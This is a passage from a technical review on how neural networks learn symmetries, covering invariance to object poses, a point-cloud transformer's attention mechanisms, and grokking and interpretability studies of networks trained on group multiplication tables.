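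The missing information was in the training set. The researchers trained a separate generative network to transform images without being told their class, then used it to augment the training data. The classifier's invariance became more even across classes. Its accuracy averaged over classes rose from 42.2 to 50.0 percent for changes in brightness and from 39.5 to 49.2 percent for changes in stroke thickness. The method brought no gain on a collection of 8,142 species, and the researchers did not try it with rotation because they knew of no generative model of this type that had learned rotation. But for brightness and stroke thickness, the generative network learned a general rule from images that the classifier had used only class by class.

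In *Emergent Neural Network Mechanisms for Generalization to Objects in Novel Orientations* (2021), Cooper, Harari and colleagues found more transfer between objects. They trained networks to tell apart 50 individual objects, such as 50 models of airplanes. They showed between 10 and 40 of these in all orientations and the rest only in a narrow set, keeping the total number of images fixed. Accuracy on the unseen orientations rose with the number of fully seen objects, for convolutional networks and for a vision transformer. It rose even when the fully seen objects were airplanes and the others were abstract figures made of blocks.

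This is evidence against the fixed-kernel picture as a complete account of real networks, because in that picture the fully seen objects would count only as examples of other labels. But networks did well mainly on three kinds of unseen view: those a small turn away from a trained view, those that looked like a trained view rotated within the picture plane, and those with a similar silhouette, such as an airplane from behind instead of from the front. A formula based on these three resemblances predicted the pattern of accuracy with a correlation above 0.8. Adding more fully seen objects mainly improved recognition of rotations in the picture plane, which keep the same parts of the object visible. Turns in depth, which reveal new parts, remained difficult.

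Cooper and colleagues also looked at neurons in the next-to-last layer. Where accuracy on unseen orientations was high, strongly active neurons tended to respond similarly to the trained and untrained views. The degree of similarity correlated closely with that for fully seen objects. This correlation suggests that partially and fully seen objects share features, but does not prove it.

Transfer can be even stronger to classes absent from training. In *Learning Online Visual Invariances for Novel Objects via Supervised and Self-Supervised Training*, Biscione and Bowers (2021) trained a convolutional network on objects from ten classes, under one transformation at a time, to decide whether two images showed the same object. On ten new classes, it was right more than 90 percent of the time for shifts, rotations in the picture plane, and changes of size, brightness and contrast. Changes of viewpoint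 were again the hardest. Ordinary classifiers also developed internal representations that stayed similar when new objects were transformed, even after training on as few as 50 objects.

This looks like the opposite of what Zhou and colleagues found, possibly because training had not tied the new classes to labels in just a few poses, as it had the rare classes. This explanation would fit the ensemble theorems, whose guarantee for new inputs no longer holds once the training set contains incomplete orbits. But the two experiments also differ in task and measure, so comparing them doesn't establish the cause.

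### Unusual poses, for people and for networks

Large vision models learn from photographs, which hardly ever show objects in some poses. This affects training much as deliberately withholding those poses would. In *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*, Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024) rendered 51 kinds of object without any background, upright and in unusual orientations. People and models chose between two labels for each image, so guessing would be right 50 percent of the time.

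| Viewer | Upright (% correct) | Unusual pose (% correct) |
|---|---|---|
| People, unlimited time | 98.0 | 98.9 |
| People, 150 milliseconds | 98.0 | 88.4 |
| People, 40 milliseconds | 90.2 | 69.8 |
| Five vision networks, average | 99.6 | 67.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.1 | 62.5 |
| GPT-4o | 100 | 84.8 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100 | 97.7 |

The best of the five vision networks, trained on 3.6 billion Instagram images, scored only 70.1 percent on unusual poses. All five scored between 91 and 100 percent on the same kind of image within ten degrees of upright, so the artificial look of the images was not the cause. The way the poses were selected did put networks at a disadvantage. Ollikka and colleagues chose nearly half of the unusual poses because another network, EfficientNet, had failed on them. On the other unusual poses, the five networks averaged 80 percent, compared with almost 100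 percent for people.

When a flickering pattern replaced the image after 40 milliseconds, people's accuracy fell to about the level of the networks, but they made different mistakes. The networks tended to fail on the same images, and all five labeled a stretcher a matchstick, perhaps because of its thin legs. People given 40 milliseconds mostly recognized it from its overall shape. The researchers suggest that people recognize unusual poses through further processing after the first glance, a step these vision networks lack.

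Gemini's near-human score is hard to interpret because its training data are secret. A high score is evidence of transfer only if the tested poses were missing from training. The researchers suggest that Gemini may have used the two labels to reconsider the picture, as people can. They also suggest that its training set may have contained more rotated objects, or even these particular objects, whose 3D models were available online. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, and the AI models tested date from 2024.

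### A transformer on point clouds

The clearest success among experiments that deliberately withheld a range of transformations is the point-cloud transformer of Santos-Escriche and colleagues. It has two blocks with one attention head each, and about 51,000 weights. Its main task was to classify objects into the ten categories of the ModelNet10 collection, using 1,024 points per object.

The researchers first varied the group of transformations and the number of transformed copies per object. Shifts, rotations, reflections and uniform changes of size preserve angles, as do their combinations, but shears and unequal stretches do not. A badly sheared chair might no longer count as a chair, so the researchers also built a dataset of five shapes with different topology: a sphere, a torus, a double torus, two separate spheres, and two linked tori. A stretched torus still has one hole, so its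 label remains correct.

On ModelNet10, the transformer needed the fewest copies for shifts and changes of size, and more for rotations and reflections. On the topological shapes, it had difficulty with transformations that distort angles, even with many copies.

The transformer's trouble with combinations, such as a rotation followed by a shift, is more puzzling, because a function that is exactly invariant to shifts and to rotations is also invariant to both together. Santos-Escriche and colleagues propose three reasons. First, shifts, rotations and changes of size together have seven degrees of freedom, so a fixed number of copies covers the possibilities more thinly. Second, the same attention layers have to satisfy several conditions at once. Third, small errors from each symmetry can accumulate. The researchers have some evidence on the second reason. When they gave the transformer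 two or four attention heads on a set of simple block shapes, results for combinations improved only slightly, and they saw no sign that different heads had specialized in different symmetries.

In the extrapolation tests, training covered rotations up to 90 degrees and testing covered rotations from 90 to 180. Training covered shifts up to 1.5 units and testing covered shifts from 1.5 to 3, with the original coordinates running from −1 to 1. For enlargements, training went up to a factor of 1.5 and testing up to 2. The researchers compared the transformer with two other architectures with about the same number of weights. DeepSets processes each point separately and adds up the results. PointNet also processes points separately, but includes small modules that predict a matrix for bringing the cloud into a standard position.

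All three architectures coped with enlargement. DeepSets had by far the lowest accuracy on the other transformations. PointNet was the most accurate overall, but the transformer was only slightly behind on rotations and reflections, even though the transformer has no alignment module. On shifts beyond the training range, the transformer was slightly more accurate than PointNet and had much smaller invariance errors. In a test on molecules, the transformer again kept most of its performance beyond the training range, though it did worst on shifts. None of these tests goes beyond twice the training range.

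### How the transformer does it

The researchers then looked for a mechanism behind each symmetry. Their equations are easiest to follow if we assume the vectors inside the transformer are the coordinates x₁, x₂, ... of the points.

**Rotation.** The attention score between points i and j is proportional to xᵢᵀBxⱼ, where B is a learned matrix. Rotating the cloud by R changes this to xᵢᵀRᵀBRxⱼ. If B is a multiple of the identity matrix, RᵀR cancels and the score depends only on the inner product of the two points. Inner products also preserve enough information for the task, because together they determine the whole cloud up to a rotation or reflection.

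B doesn't have to be this simple. Attention turns the scores of point i into weights that sum to 1, and adding the same number to all the scores leaves the weights unchanged. So for the weights to stay constant under the rotation, only the differences between each point's scores have to stay the same. In the trained transformer, the weights were nearly constant.

**Translation.** Suppose a layer subtracts from each point a weighted average of all points, with attention weights aᵢⱼ. If every point moves by t and the weights stay the same, then

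(xᵢ + t) − Σⱼ aᵢⱼ(xⱼ + t) = xᵢ − Σⱼ aᵢⱼxⱼ,

because the weights for each i sum to 1. Equal weights would subtract the center of the cloud. Subtracting a landmark, as the trained transformer appears to do, means putting nearly all the weight on one point.

This subtraction depends on a residual connection, a path that adds a layer's input to its output. The researchers therefore trained two reduced networks on the topological shapes, both made of attention and normalization layers. The one with residual connections became invariant to shifts and solved the task, but the one without them could not do both. A reduced network without residual connections learned the same task with changes of size, which suggests that the failure with shifts was not simply because removing the connections makes training harder.

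**Scale.** A transformer's normalization layers subtract the mean μ of each point's features and divide by their standard deviation σ. Multiplying the features by c also multiplies μ and σ by c, so (cx − cμ)/(cσ) equals (x − μ)/σ and the layer's output stays the same. Residual connections carry unnormalized values around these layers, so scale can still affect the full transformer. The trained network reduced this effect in its second block, where the attention outputs were much longer than the vectors on the residual path.

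Transformers trained on simple block shapes showed the same signs of all three mechanisms. The evidence is stronger for some mechanisms than for others. For translation, the ablation shows that a reduced network needs the residual connection. For scale, it shows that attention and normalization are sufficient. For rotation, the main evidence is that the attention weights are stable, which fits the proposed use of inner products but could have other causes.

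### Why images and point clouds give different results

Perin and Deny's image networks failed on a single withheld pose, but the point-cloud transformer extrapolated over 90 degrees, even though it has no built-in rotation symmetry either. This difference has at least three possible explanations.

One possible explanation is the format of the input. The order of the points in a point cloud makes no difference to the transformer, so permutation symmetry is built in. Rotating a point cloud applies the same small matrix to every point, whereas rotating an image moves the contents of each pixel to a different place. The comparison of architectures partly tests this explanation. DeepSets receives the same coordinates and has the same permutation symmetry, but it did badly on rotations and shifts, so these two advantages are not sufficient.

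The transformer can also compare points directly through inner products, while DeepSets has no step that compares two points before adding everything up. This difference is consistent with the results, but the two architectures differ in other ways. The vision transformer in Perin and Deny's experiments failed despite having attention, but its attention compared descriptions of image patches, which change in complicated ways when the image rotates. Santos-Escriche and colleagues leave images to future work, so nobody has checked in their setting whether using coordinates explains the different outcomes.

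The remaining explanation is a difference in training data. The point-cloud experiments transformed every category over the same range, and no category appeared in the withheld range. In Perin and Deny's experiments, the other nine digits appeared in the pose withheld from the tenth, which could lead the network to mislabel the tenth digit in that pose. A direct test would rotate nine categories of point clouds fully and the tenth only partly, but the point-cloud study did not do this. The image experiments suggest that coverage is only part of the explanation. Cooper and colleagues found some transfer despite uneven coverage, and Moskalev and colleagues found separate features for each orientation even though they had augmented every class.

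## Networks trained on small algebra tasks

In small algebra tasks, the experimenter chooses a finite group and trains a network to combine its members, so the correct rule is known. There are few enough inputs to test them all, and the networks are small enough for researchers to read the computation from the weights. With images, by contrast, researchers have to infer which features a network uses, and they may not even agree on the symmetry of the task, as the case of 6 and 9 showed.

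### The task and the delay

The multiplication table of a group lists the product ab for every pair of members a and b. On a clock with seven hours, the product is addition modulo 7, so 5 and 4 give 2. Another group commonly used in these experiments is S₅, the 120 ways to shuffle five cards, where ab means "shuffle by b, then by a". Its table has 14,400 entries. The network trains on a random part of the table, often 40 percent, and must fill in the rest. Every member of the group occurs in training, so only the combinations are new.

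The network receives each member as a list of numbers that are all zero except for a single 1, so the input contains no information about which shuffles resemble each other. The usual network has one hidden layer. Each neuron in that layer learns one number for each possible a and one for each possible b. It adds the numbers for the given a and b, then outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise, an operation called ReLU. The network scores each candidate answer c with a weighted sum of the neurons' outputs and picks the one with the highest score.

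For any g and h in the group, replacing a with ga and b with bh changes the answer from ab to g(ab)h. These symmetries of the task can turn any pair into any other, so the whole multiplication table is a single orbit. A network that had these symmetries exactly and answered one pair correctly would answer all of them correctly.

A network that predicts by similarity alone can't use this. In the kernel limit of a fully connected network, the similarity of two pairs depends only on how many members they share in the same position. The training pairs closest to a missing pair (a, b) are those that share a or b with it, and their answers all differ from ab, because ab′ equals ab only if b′ equals b. Similarity therefore pulls the prediction away from the correct answer. A network that fills in the table must have changed its features during training, which Perin and Deny's theory doesn't cover.

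Networks often fit their training set long before their accuracy on the remaining entries jumps. This delayed jump is called grokking, and Power and colleagues first reported it in 2022 on tasks like this one. In *Grokking as a Subspace Search*, Jeong, Kim and Hwang (2026) measured the delay in twenty networks trained on 40 percent of the S₅ table. All twenty had fit the training set by step 400, but they took a median of 64,050 steps to reach 95 percent accuracy on the other entries, with a range of 27,600 to 160,500.

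Each of these steps used the whole training set. When Jeong and colleagues trained in small batches, the networks needed about a fortieth as many passes through the data, and they memorized and generalized at almost the same time. The delay therefore depends heavily on the training procedure. Because delays can be this long, Perin and Deny's digit networks could still have jumped if the experiments had run longer.

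### Adding numbers on a circle

Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out in 2023 how a trained network adds numbers modulo 113. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, restate the circuit as a special case of a method for all finite groups. The network stores each number a as the cosine and sine of the angle 2πka/p, where p is the modulus and the whole number k is a frequency. This places the numbers on a circle, so adding two numbers amounts to adding their angles. With p = 7 and k = 1, the number 5 lies five sevenths of the way around and 4 lies four sevenths. Their sum is nine sevenths of a turn, which ends at the position of 2.

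The network uses several circles at once, each with its own frequency, and scores a candidate answer c by

score(c) = Σ cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p),

where the sum runs over the chosen frequencies. Every cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer. Wrong answers score lower, by an amount that depends on their distance from the right one. For p = 7 the scores are:

| Distance of c from the right answer | k = 1 | k = 1, 2 | k = 1, 2, 3 |
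|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (right answer) | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 1 | 0.62 | 0.40 | −0.5 |
| 2 | −0.22 | −1.12 | −0.5 |
| 3 | −0.90 | −0.28 | −0.5 |
| Lead over the runner-up | 0.38 | 1.60 | 3.5 |

One frequency is enough to rank the right answer first, but its neighbors on the circle score close behind. A second frequency orders the numbers differently around its circle, so the right answer has different neighbors there. With all three frequencies, the six wrong answers tie at −0.5. The extra frequencies matter more for larger p. For p = 113, a single frequency gives the right answer a lead of only about 0.0015 over the nearest wrong answers.

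The score depends only on a + b − c, so adding the same number to both a and c leaves it unchanged. The circuit is therefore exactly equivariant, whichever frequencies it uses. Each frequency corresponds to an irreducible representation of the group. Researchers have since found similar circular representations of the months of the year in language models.

It isn't obvious how neurons that only add their two inputs can compute the cosine of a sum. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition*, study networks whose neurons square their sum instead of applying ReLU, which makes the arithmetic easier to follow. Write θ for 2πk/p. A trained neuron adds cos(θa + u) and cos(θb + v), where u and v are phases that differ between neurons. Squaring the sum produces, among other terms,

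2 cos(θa + u) cos(θb + v) = cos(θ(a + b) + u + v) + cos(θ(a − b) + u − v).

The first term on the right contains a + b. In the trained networks, the neuron's output weight for c follows cos(θc + u + v), whose phase is the sum of the two input phases. Multiplying the first term by this weight gives ½ cos(θ(a + b − c)) plus a wave that still depends on u and v. He and colleagues found that the phases are spread evenly and independently over the neurons. With this spread, all terms that depend on the phases average to zero, leaving only the cosine of θ(a + b − c).

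### Irreps or cosets

For groups in which the order of multiplication matters, the matrices of an irrep replace angles. In the algorithm that Chughtai and colleagues propose, the network looks up the matrices ρ(a) and ρ(b) of its two inputs, multiplies them to get ρ(ab), and scores c by the trace of ρ(ab)ρ(c⁻¹), the sum of the entries on its diagonal. If c = ab, the product is the identity matrix, which has the largest possible trace. For rotations, the trace is 2 cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p), so the circle circuit is a special case of this algorithm.

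They examined one S₅ network with 128 neurons in detail and found that it used two irreps. The one-dimensional sign irrep records whether a shuffle takes an even or odd number of swaps. The four-dimensional standard irrep can be pictured as five evenly spaced points on a sphere in four-dimensional space, which a shuffle rearranges in the same way as the cards. Of the neurons, 119 belonged to the standard irrep and 7 to the sign irrep, while 2 were never active. The traces for these two irreps explained 84.8 percent of the variance in the network's scores, and discarding the rest of the scores lowered the loss on unseen pairs. Removing the part of the neurons' activity that corresponds to ρ(ab) in the standard irrep raised the loss from about 0.000002 to 7.55, which is worse than random guessing.

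In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2024) repeated the setup with 128 networks on S₅ and 100 on the shuffles of six cards, and reached a different conclusion. In S₅, the shuffles that leave the first card in place form a subgroup, a group inside the group. The shuffles that move the first card to the second place form a shifted copy of this subgroup, called a coset. There are five cosets, one for each place the card can end up, with 24 shuffles in each. For almost every neuron, the researchers found a subgroup for which the neuron's input numbers were nearly constant within each coset.

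A typical neuron checks whether the combined shuffle ab moves the card in place i to place j. It gives each of the five places a different value, such as 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4. Suppose b moves the card in place i to place m, and a moves the card in place n to place j. The neuron adds the value of n and subtracts the value of m. The result is zero exactly when n and m are the same place, which happens exactly when ab moves i to j, so a nonzero result rules out that move. ReLU also turns negative results into zero, so the neuron misses half of these cases and the network needs other neurons with the opposite signs.

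This account, unlike the matrix account, predicts that replacing ReLU with the absolute value should help. If neurons detect whether a sum is zero, negative sums would then count too. The change reduced the average loss from about 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 4 × 10⁻¹³. Reversing the sign of the numbers for a alone brought accuracy to zero, while reversing it for both a and b left accuracy at 100 percent, as expected if only the cancellation matters. Stander and colleagues also argued that the match between scores and traces would arise from counting shared cosets. Except for the sign irrep, they could not find the matrix lookup or multiplication that the earlier work had reported.

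Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found that both teams had described real properties of the same neurons. All the networks they examined had neurons confined to single irreps and nearly constant on cosets. A neuron can have both properties at once. If its number for a shuffle depends only on which card goes to one particular position, it is constant on cosets. If the five possible values also sum to zero, as in the example above, it lies in the standard irrep too.

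Both accounts lacked a precise description of how the neurons combine. Wu and colleagues' version has a neuron for each of the 25 pairs of places i and j. When it fires, it lowers the score of every shuffle that carries i to j and slightly raises the scores of the others. The network works by elimination. The right answer is never penalized, because the neurons that could lower its score each have a sum of zero and don't fire. Every wrong answer c is penalized. Five neurons could lower its score, one for each card. Across these five, n and m each take every place once, so the five sums add up to zero. Since c is wrong, at least one sum isn't zero, so at least one must be positive, and that neuron fires.

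To test their explanation, the researchers wrote a program based on it that calculates a guaranteed minimum accuracy from a network's weights without trying every pair. If the explanation is right, the idealized circuit is equivariant on both sides, so checking one pair covers the whole table. The program then only has to bound how far the real network departs from that circuit. Among 100 networks trained on S₅, it guaranteed at least 95 percent accuracy for 45, in about a third of the time needed to test every pair. A program based on the coset explanation gave no useful guarantee for any network, but the researchers note that this isn't strong evidence against that explanation, since their program may have set the minimum too low.

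Wu and colleagues' own explanation also gave no guarantee for about half the networks. Many of these networks violated an assumption of the elimination argument. In some, the five values differed from neuron to neuron, and in others, some pairs of places had no neuron. Wu and colleagues also repeated the interventions of Stander and colleagues on a network that the coset account cannot describe, and the effects were in the same direction as before. So although the interventions could have shown the coset account to be wrong, passing them supports it only weakly.

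This evidence about the 45 networks is much stronger than the evidence from the point-cloud transformer's attention patterns. It shows that a shared computation produces the correct answers across the orbit, although nothing in the architecture enforces the symmetry.

### Why a neuron settles on one irrep

*Harmonics of Learning* showed that invariance can force a network's weights to match irreps, but not whether gradient descent finds such weights. A proof by He and colleagues shows that it does for group multiplication, under several conditions. The network trains on the complete multiplication table, each neuron squares the sum of its weighted inputs, and the network's outputs start close to zero. Each neuron's two input weight vectors and its output weight vector keep a fixed length. Gradient descent takes infinitely small steps, and the proof replaces the loss with an approximation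 that is accurate while the outputs are small. Under these conditions, for almost every random start, all three of a neuron's weight vectors end up in a single irrep (together with its complex conjugate, if that is a different irrep).

The reason is easiest to see for addition modulo p. While the outputs are small, the neurons barely affect one another, and training moves each one separately toward a maximum of a sum over frequencies. Each frequency contributes the product of its amplitudes in the three lists, multiplied by a factor that is largest when the phases line up. Because the lists have fixed lengths, the squared amplitudes in each list have a fixed total, say 1. If all three lists contain only the same single frequency, the product is 1. If each list is split evenly between the same two frequencies, each amplitude is 1/√2, and the sum is only 2 × (1/√2)³, or about 0.71. An even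 split is unstable, so a small lead for one frequency grows until the others vanish. For commutative groups, where the order of the elements being combined doesn't matter, He and colleagues prove that the frequency with the initial lead is the one that remains.

For matrix irreps, the same pressure also acts within the irrep and reduces a neuron's matrix of coefficients to rank one, so that it is built from a single pair of directions. The neurons that Wu and colleagues describe have this form. In their networks, one of the two directions also points to one of a few points that the group permutes, which the theorem doesn't require. This alignment produces the cosets.

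The theorem is about features and doesn't by itself show that the network gives the right answers. He and colleagues prove for commutative groups that the neurons together give the correct answer for every pair, but they rely on experiments for other groups. The result also can't establish generalization, because the network trains on the complete table, which leaves no unseen entries to test.

### How much of the table is enough

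*Provable Scaling Laws of Feature Emergence from Learning Dynamics of Grokking* (Tian, 2025) examines what happens when entries are missing from the training set. The analysis again covers squaring neurons, during the stage of training when they learn independently. When the training set contains all M² entries of the table for a group with M members, the irreps are the stable endpoints. Tian proves that a random sample on the order of d²M log M entries preserves the endpoints for irreps of dimension d with high probability. The fraction of the table needed therefore shrinks roughly as (log M)/M, so going from 100 members to 1,000 cuts it by a factor of almost seven. In experiments on modular addition, the boundary between memorizing and generalizing followed this prediction closely. By the same bound, a four-dimensional irrep needs sixteen times as many entries as a one-dimensional one.

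Training may not reach an endpoint even if it is preserved. When 20 percent of the addition table modulo 127 was used for training, small steps led to circular features and larger steps led to memorization. The outcome also depends on which entries are used, and Tian proves that memorizing is the only stable outcome if all the training pairs have the same answer.

Networks can also learn rules with less symmetry than multiplication. In *Learning Words in Groups*, Shutman, Louidor and Tessler (2025) trained networks on longer expressions such as aba, using 50 to 80 percent of the pairs. Median accuracy on the remaining pairs was between 92 and 100 percent in the cases they list, and the best runs reached 100 percent in all of them. Here, multiplying a and b by arbitrary group members no longer changes the answer in a simple way. Replacing a by gag⁻¹ and b by gbg⁻¹ still changes it in a simple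 way, but these replacements can turn a pair into at most M others, so the table splits into at least M orbits. One correct entry therefore no longer determines the rest, so these networks must have learned more than the symmetry.

### What happens during the delay

The network changes gradually during training, even though its test accuracy jumps. Chughtai and colleagues tracked the part of the network's scores that comes from the irreps separately from the rest. The general circuit began to improve while accuracy on unseen pairs was still poor. Accuracy jumped later, as the network lost the memorized part that had been interfering with the general circuit.

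*Intrinsic Task Symmetry Drives Generalization in Algorithmic Tasks* divides training into three stages. The network first memorizes, then acquires the symmetries of the task, and then organizes its internal geometry. To detect the second stage, the researchers measured how much the network's predictions differ on inputs related by a symmetry, such as a + b and b + a. In 20 runs per task, networks reliably reached perfect test accuracy when this difference fell below a certain level. They saw the same pattern when networks had to work out distances in a graph or comparisons such as "John is older than Mary".

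"Symmetry" has a broader meaning here than elsewhere. For addition, it covers commutativity and associativity, (a + b) + c = a + (b + c). Swapping the two inputs is a transformation in the usual sense, but associativity is a relation between several entries of the addition table. The timing is weaker evidence than it may seem, because any network that answers every pair correctly satisfies both rules. Training methods that encouraged the symmetry made networks generalize earlier, which is better evidence that it plays a causal role.

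Jeong and colleagues tested cause and effect more directly by calculating which subspace the network should end up using. They proved that only subspaces made of complete irreps respect the symmetry on both sides. The irreps must also distinguish all members of the group. The sign irrep fails this test because it treats all 60 even shuffles alike. On S₅, the two smallest subspaces that meet both conditions each take up 16 of the 120 input dimensions, one for each four-dimensional irrep.

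When the researchers confined the network to such a subspace, the median time to generalize fell from 64,050 steps to 150, before the network had fit its training set. With a random subspace of the same size, the network couldn't fit the training set. They also confined networks to irreps that cannot distinguish all members of the group, and calculated a ceiling on accuracy in advance. The sign irrep, for example, distinguishes only even answers from odd ones, which leaves 60 equally common candidates, so the ceiling over the whole table is 1/60. Across 163 configurations and seventeen groups, no network exceeded the ceiling for its own test set. This confirms what information the task requires, but it reveals little about gradient descent because the ceiling would hold for any learning method.

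The unrestricted runs are more informative on that point. At step 10,000, the sign irrep made up 96 percent of the part of the scores that irreps explain, so the network had learned to distinguish even from odd permutations long before it could solve the task. Its input weights slowly moved into one of the two 16-dimensional subspaces. The share of their squared size in that subspace was 13 percent at the start, 54.5 percent in the median run when it generalized, and 90.5 percent at the end. The weights kept moving after the network generalized, which is consistent with the third stage of the account above.

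To check that this movement sets the delay, the researchers paused training at step 5,000 and rotated the weights toward the subspace. The network then generalized 2.4 times sooner, compared with 1.1 times sooner after an equally large rotation toward a random subspace.

The length of the delay cannot be calculated from the group in the same way. Jeong and colleagues fitted a curve,

steps to generalize = t₀ + Cα⁻ᵖ,

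where α is the initial share of the weights in the subspace and t₀, C and p are constants. They fitted it to 65 runs that had been given a head start and used it to predict the ordinary runs. The prediction was 63,158 steps, within 1.4 percent of the observed median. But the constants come from training runs, and the exponent p varied between 3.16 and 4.18 depending on the fit and the training data.

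Weight decay, which steadily pulls all weights toward zero, also affects the delay, though researchers disagree about how essential it is. Without it, the S₅ networks didn't generalize within 100,000 steps. Tian's networks, trained on 40 percent of the table for addition modulo 71, also didn't generalize without it in the run shown. But *Intrinsic Task Symmetry Drives Generalization in Algorithmic Tasks* reports perfect test accuracy without weight decay for networks trained on 80 percent of a modular addition table. More training data may make up for the lack of weight decay, but the experiments differ in other ways too.

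### Differences between runs

Any set of irreps that distinguishes all members of the group can solve the task, so two networks with perfect accuracy may use different sets. Chughtai and colleagues trained 50 networks on S₅ from different random starts. Most used two irreps, usually the sign and standard irreps, but some used more. The other four-dimensional irrep and the two five-dimensional ones appeared less often, and the six-dimensional one never appeared. Transformers consistently used fewer irreps than the simpler networks, despite having more weights.

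Dimension alone doesn't explain these preferences, since the standard irrep was much more common than the other irrep of dimension four. Wu and colleagues suggest this is because a complete circuit for the standard irrep needs only 25 neurons, while the other needs 100. These sizes follow from the smallest set of points that the group permutes, which has five members in the standard irrep and ten in the other. This may also be why all twenty of Jeong and colleagues' ordinary runs learned the same one of these two irreps, though they consider the question open. Slightly favoring the other irrep at the start was enough to reverse the outcome.

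He and colleagues' results seem to conflict with this pattern. In their experiments on the shuffles of four cards, neurons learned larger irreps more often, because a random start gives these irreps a larger share of the weights. But they trained those networks on the complete table. If larger irreps need more entries, as Tian proves for a related setting, networks trained on an incomplete table could learn them less often. No one has tested this explanation by varying only the fraction of the table used for training.

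### Why this is a favorable case

These networks learn a true symmetry that no one built in, and they apply it to combinations they have never seen. Several features of the task make this easier than learning that a chair can be upside down. In multiplication, the symmetry determines the entire rule, and the labels depend on nothing else, whereas a photograph has many other properties that can help a network guess the category. Each member of the group also has its own input symbol, so the group acts just by exchanging symbols. Jeong and colleagues note that their calculation no longer applies when an ordinary encoder processes the input first.

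Withholding entries at random also helps the network. In a random 40 percent of the S₅ table, each shuffle appears as the first input about 48 times, each time with a different partner, which gives the network plenty of evidence about where to place it. If one shuffle never appeared as the first input, the loss would provide no information about its numbers, so the network could not fill in that row. Perin and Deny's missing pose is closer to this second case, since it was absent from every example of one digit. The training entries also have to single out the right group, because an incomplete table may fit more than one.

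## Training data that fit more than one rule

Two natural ways to combine the numbers 0 to 3 are addition modulo 4 and bitwise exclusive-or (XOR), which compares the numbers in binary and puts a 1 wherever their digits differ. Addition modulo 4 turns 3 and 2 into 1. XOR gives the same result, because 3 is 11 in binary and 2 is 10, which combine to 01. XOR is binary addition without carrying, so the two operations differ only when the last digits produce a carry. This happens only when both numbers are odd, so the operations agree on 12 of the 16 pairs. Where a cell in the table has two entries, the left one is from addition and the right one is from XOR.

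| | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| **1** | 1 | 2 or 0 | 3 | 0 or 2 |
| **2** | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| **3** | 3 | 0 or 2 | 1 | 2 or 0 |

Both operations form groups, but the groups have different symmetries. Under addition, raising one input by 1 raises the answer by 1 (modulo 4). Under XOR, changing the last binary digit of one input changes the last binary digit of the answer. Applying these symmetries to the left input of the shared entry "0 and 1 give 1" produces "1 and 1 give 2" for addition and "1 and 1 give 0" for XOR.

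A network trained on the 12 shared entries can reach zero loss with either rule or with any other way of filling the four gaps, so 4⁴ = 256 tables fit the data. In a group's table, every number appears exactly once in each row and column, and of these 256 tables, only those for addition and XOR meet this condition. A learner that considered only groups would therefore need just one more entry to identify the rule, but the loss doesn't restrict a network to groups.

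### Networks trained on the overlap of two groups

Researchers have run this experiment on larger groups, using the one-hidden-layer networks that can learn the S₅ table. We can describe each member of S₅ as an even shuffle of five cards plus an on/off switch. If the first member's switch is on, two particular cards trade roles in the second member's shuffle. In the other group, A₅ × Z₂, the switch has no effect on the shuffles. The two tables therefore agree whenever the first member's switch is off, or the second member's shuffle is one of the 6 out of 60 that the trade leaves unchanged. Together, these cases make up 55 percent of the entries.

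The researchers trained 100 networks on the whole overlap. About 90 percent learned neither group, 4 percent learned S₅, and 6 percent learned A₅ × Z₂. The networks that learned neither group gave varied answers outside the overlap that were generally not a simple mixture of the two rules. Yet when they trained networks on a random 60 percent of the overlap, every network filled in the rest of the overlap correctly. A network's perfect accuracy on unseen entries from the overlap was therefore little evidence of how it would fill in the other 45 percent of the table.

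A larger run paired S₄, the group of shuffles of four cards, with the corresponding alternative, A₄ × Z₂. Of 10,000 networks, 93 percent learned neither, 6.5 percent learned S₄ and 0.5 percent learned A₄ × Z₂. When a commutative group was paired with a noncommutative one, networks learned only the commutative group. The researchers had expected this because the commutative group seems simpler, but they found no measure of a group's complexity that predicted which group networks learned more often in every pair.

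They also tried addition modulo 100 against a rival that differs from it in the same way as XOR differs from addition modulo 4. No network learned either group. The researchers suspect this was because some answers were more common than others in the overlap. The small table above has this imbalance too, since odd answers fill 8 of the 12 shared entries.

The researchers compared what each of the 10,000 networks learned with its final training loss, the overall size of its weights, and its local learning coefficient. This coefficient measures a solution's complexity, and is lower when the weights can change more freely without raising the loss. Networks that learned S₄ tended to have low values on all three measures. Those that learned A₄ × Z₂ tended to have a higher loss and coefficient, but both were still lower than was typical of networks that learned neither group. Many networks that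 learned neither also had low values, however. The loss and the coefficient were so closely correlated that the experiment couldn't show which mattered.

The researchers also took networks that had already learned S₅ from a random sample of its table and continued training them on the overlap alone. Seven percent partly lost S₅ while remaining perfect on the overlap. Even a network that has learned the true rule can partly lose it, because training on the overlap doesn't correct errors in the rest of the table.

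### When the simpler rule is wrong

When training data fit more than one rule, training may favor the simplest, which need not be the true one. *Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum* (Abbe, Bengio and colleagues, 2023) measures simplicity by degree. If we write each bit as +1 or −1, every function of the bits is a weighted sum of products of bits, and its degree is the number of bits in the longest product. The paper reports that several kinds of network fit the training data with a function of the lowest possible degree.

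They prove this for networks with random hidden features, in the limit of many inputs. These features contain long products only weakly, so fitting long products takes large weights, whereas gradient descent starting from zero finds the solution with the smallest weights. Perin and Deny's kernel formula penalizes fast waves for a similar reason.

In one experiment, a transformer had to learn the product x₀x₁ from inputs of 15 bits, but never saw an input with x₀ and x₁ both equal to −1. On all other inputs, the product equals x₀ + x₁ − 1, which has a lower degree. On the withheld inputs, the product is 1, but the lower-degree formula gives −3. The transformer learned almost exactly the lower-degree formula.

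If the even numbers from 0 to 3 are coded as +1 and the odd ones as −1, the code of the answer is the product of the input codes under both addition and XOR. The missing pairs are exactly those where both codes are −1. A network that receives binary digits and tends to learn low-degree rules would therefore give odd answers for these pairs, although the correct answers are even in both groups. For the other binary digit, the lowest-degree rule is XOR. Together, these rules combine 1 and 1 into 1, which is wrong in both groups.

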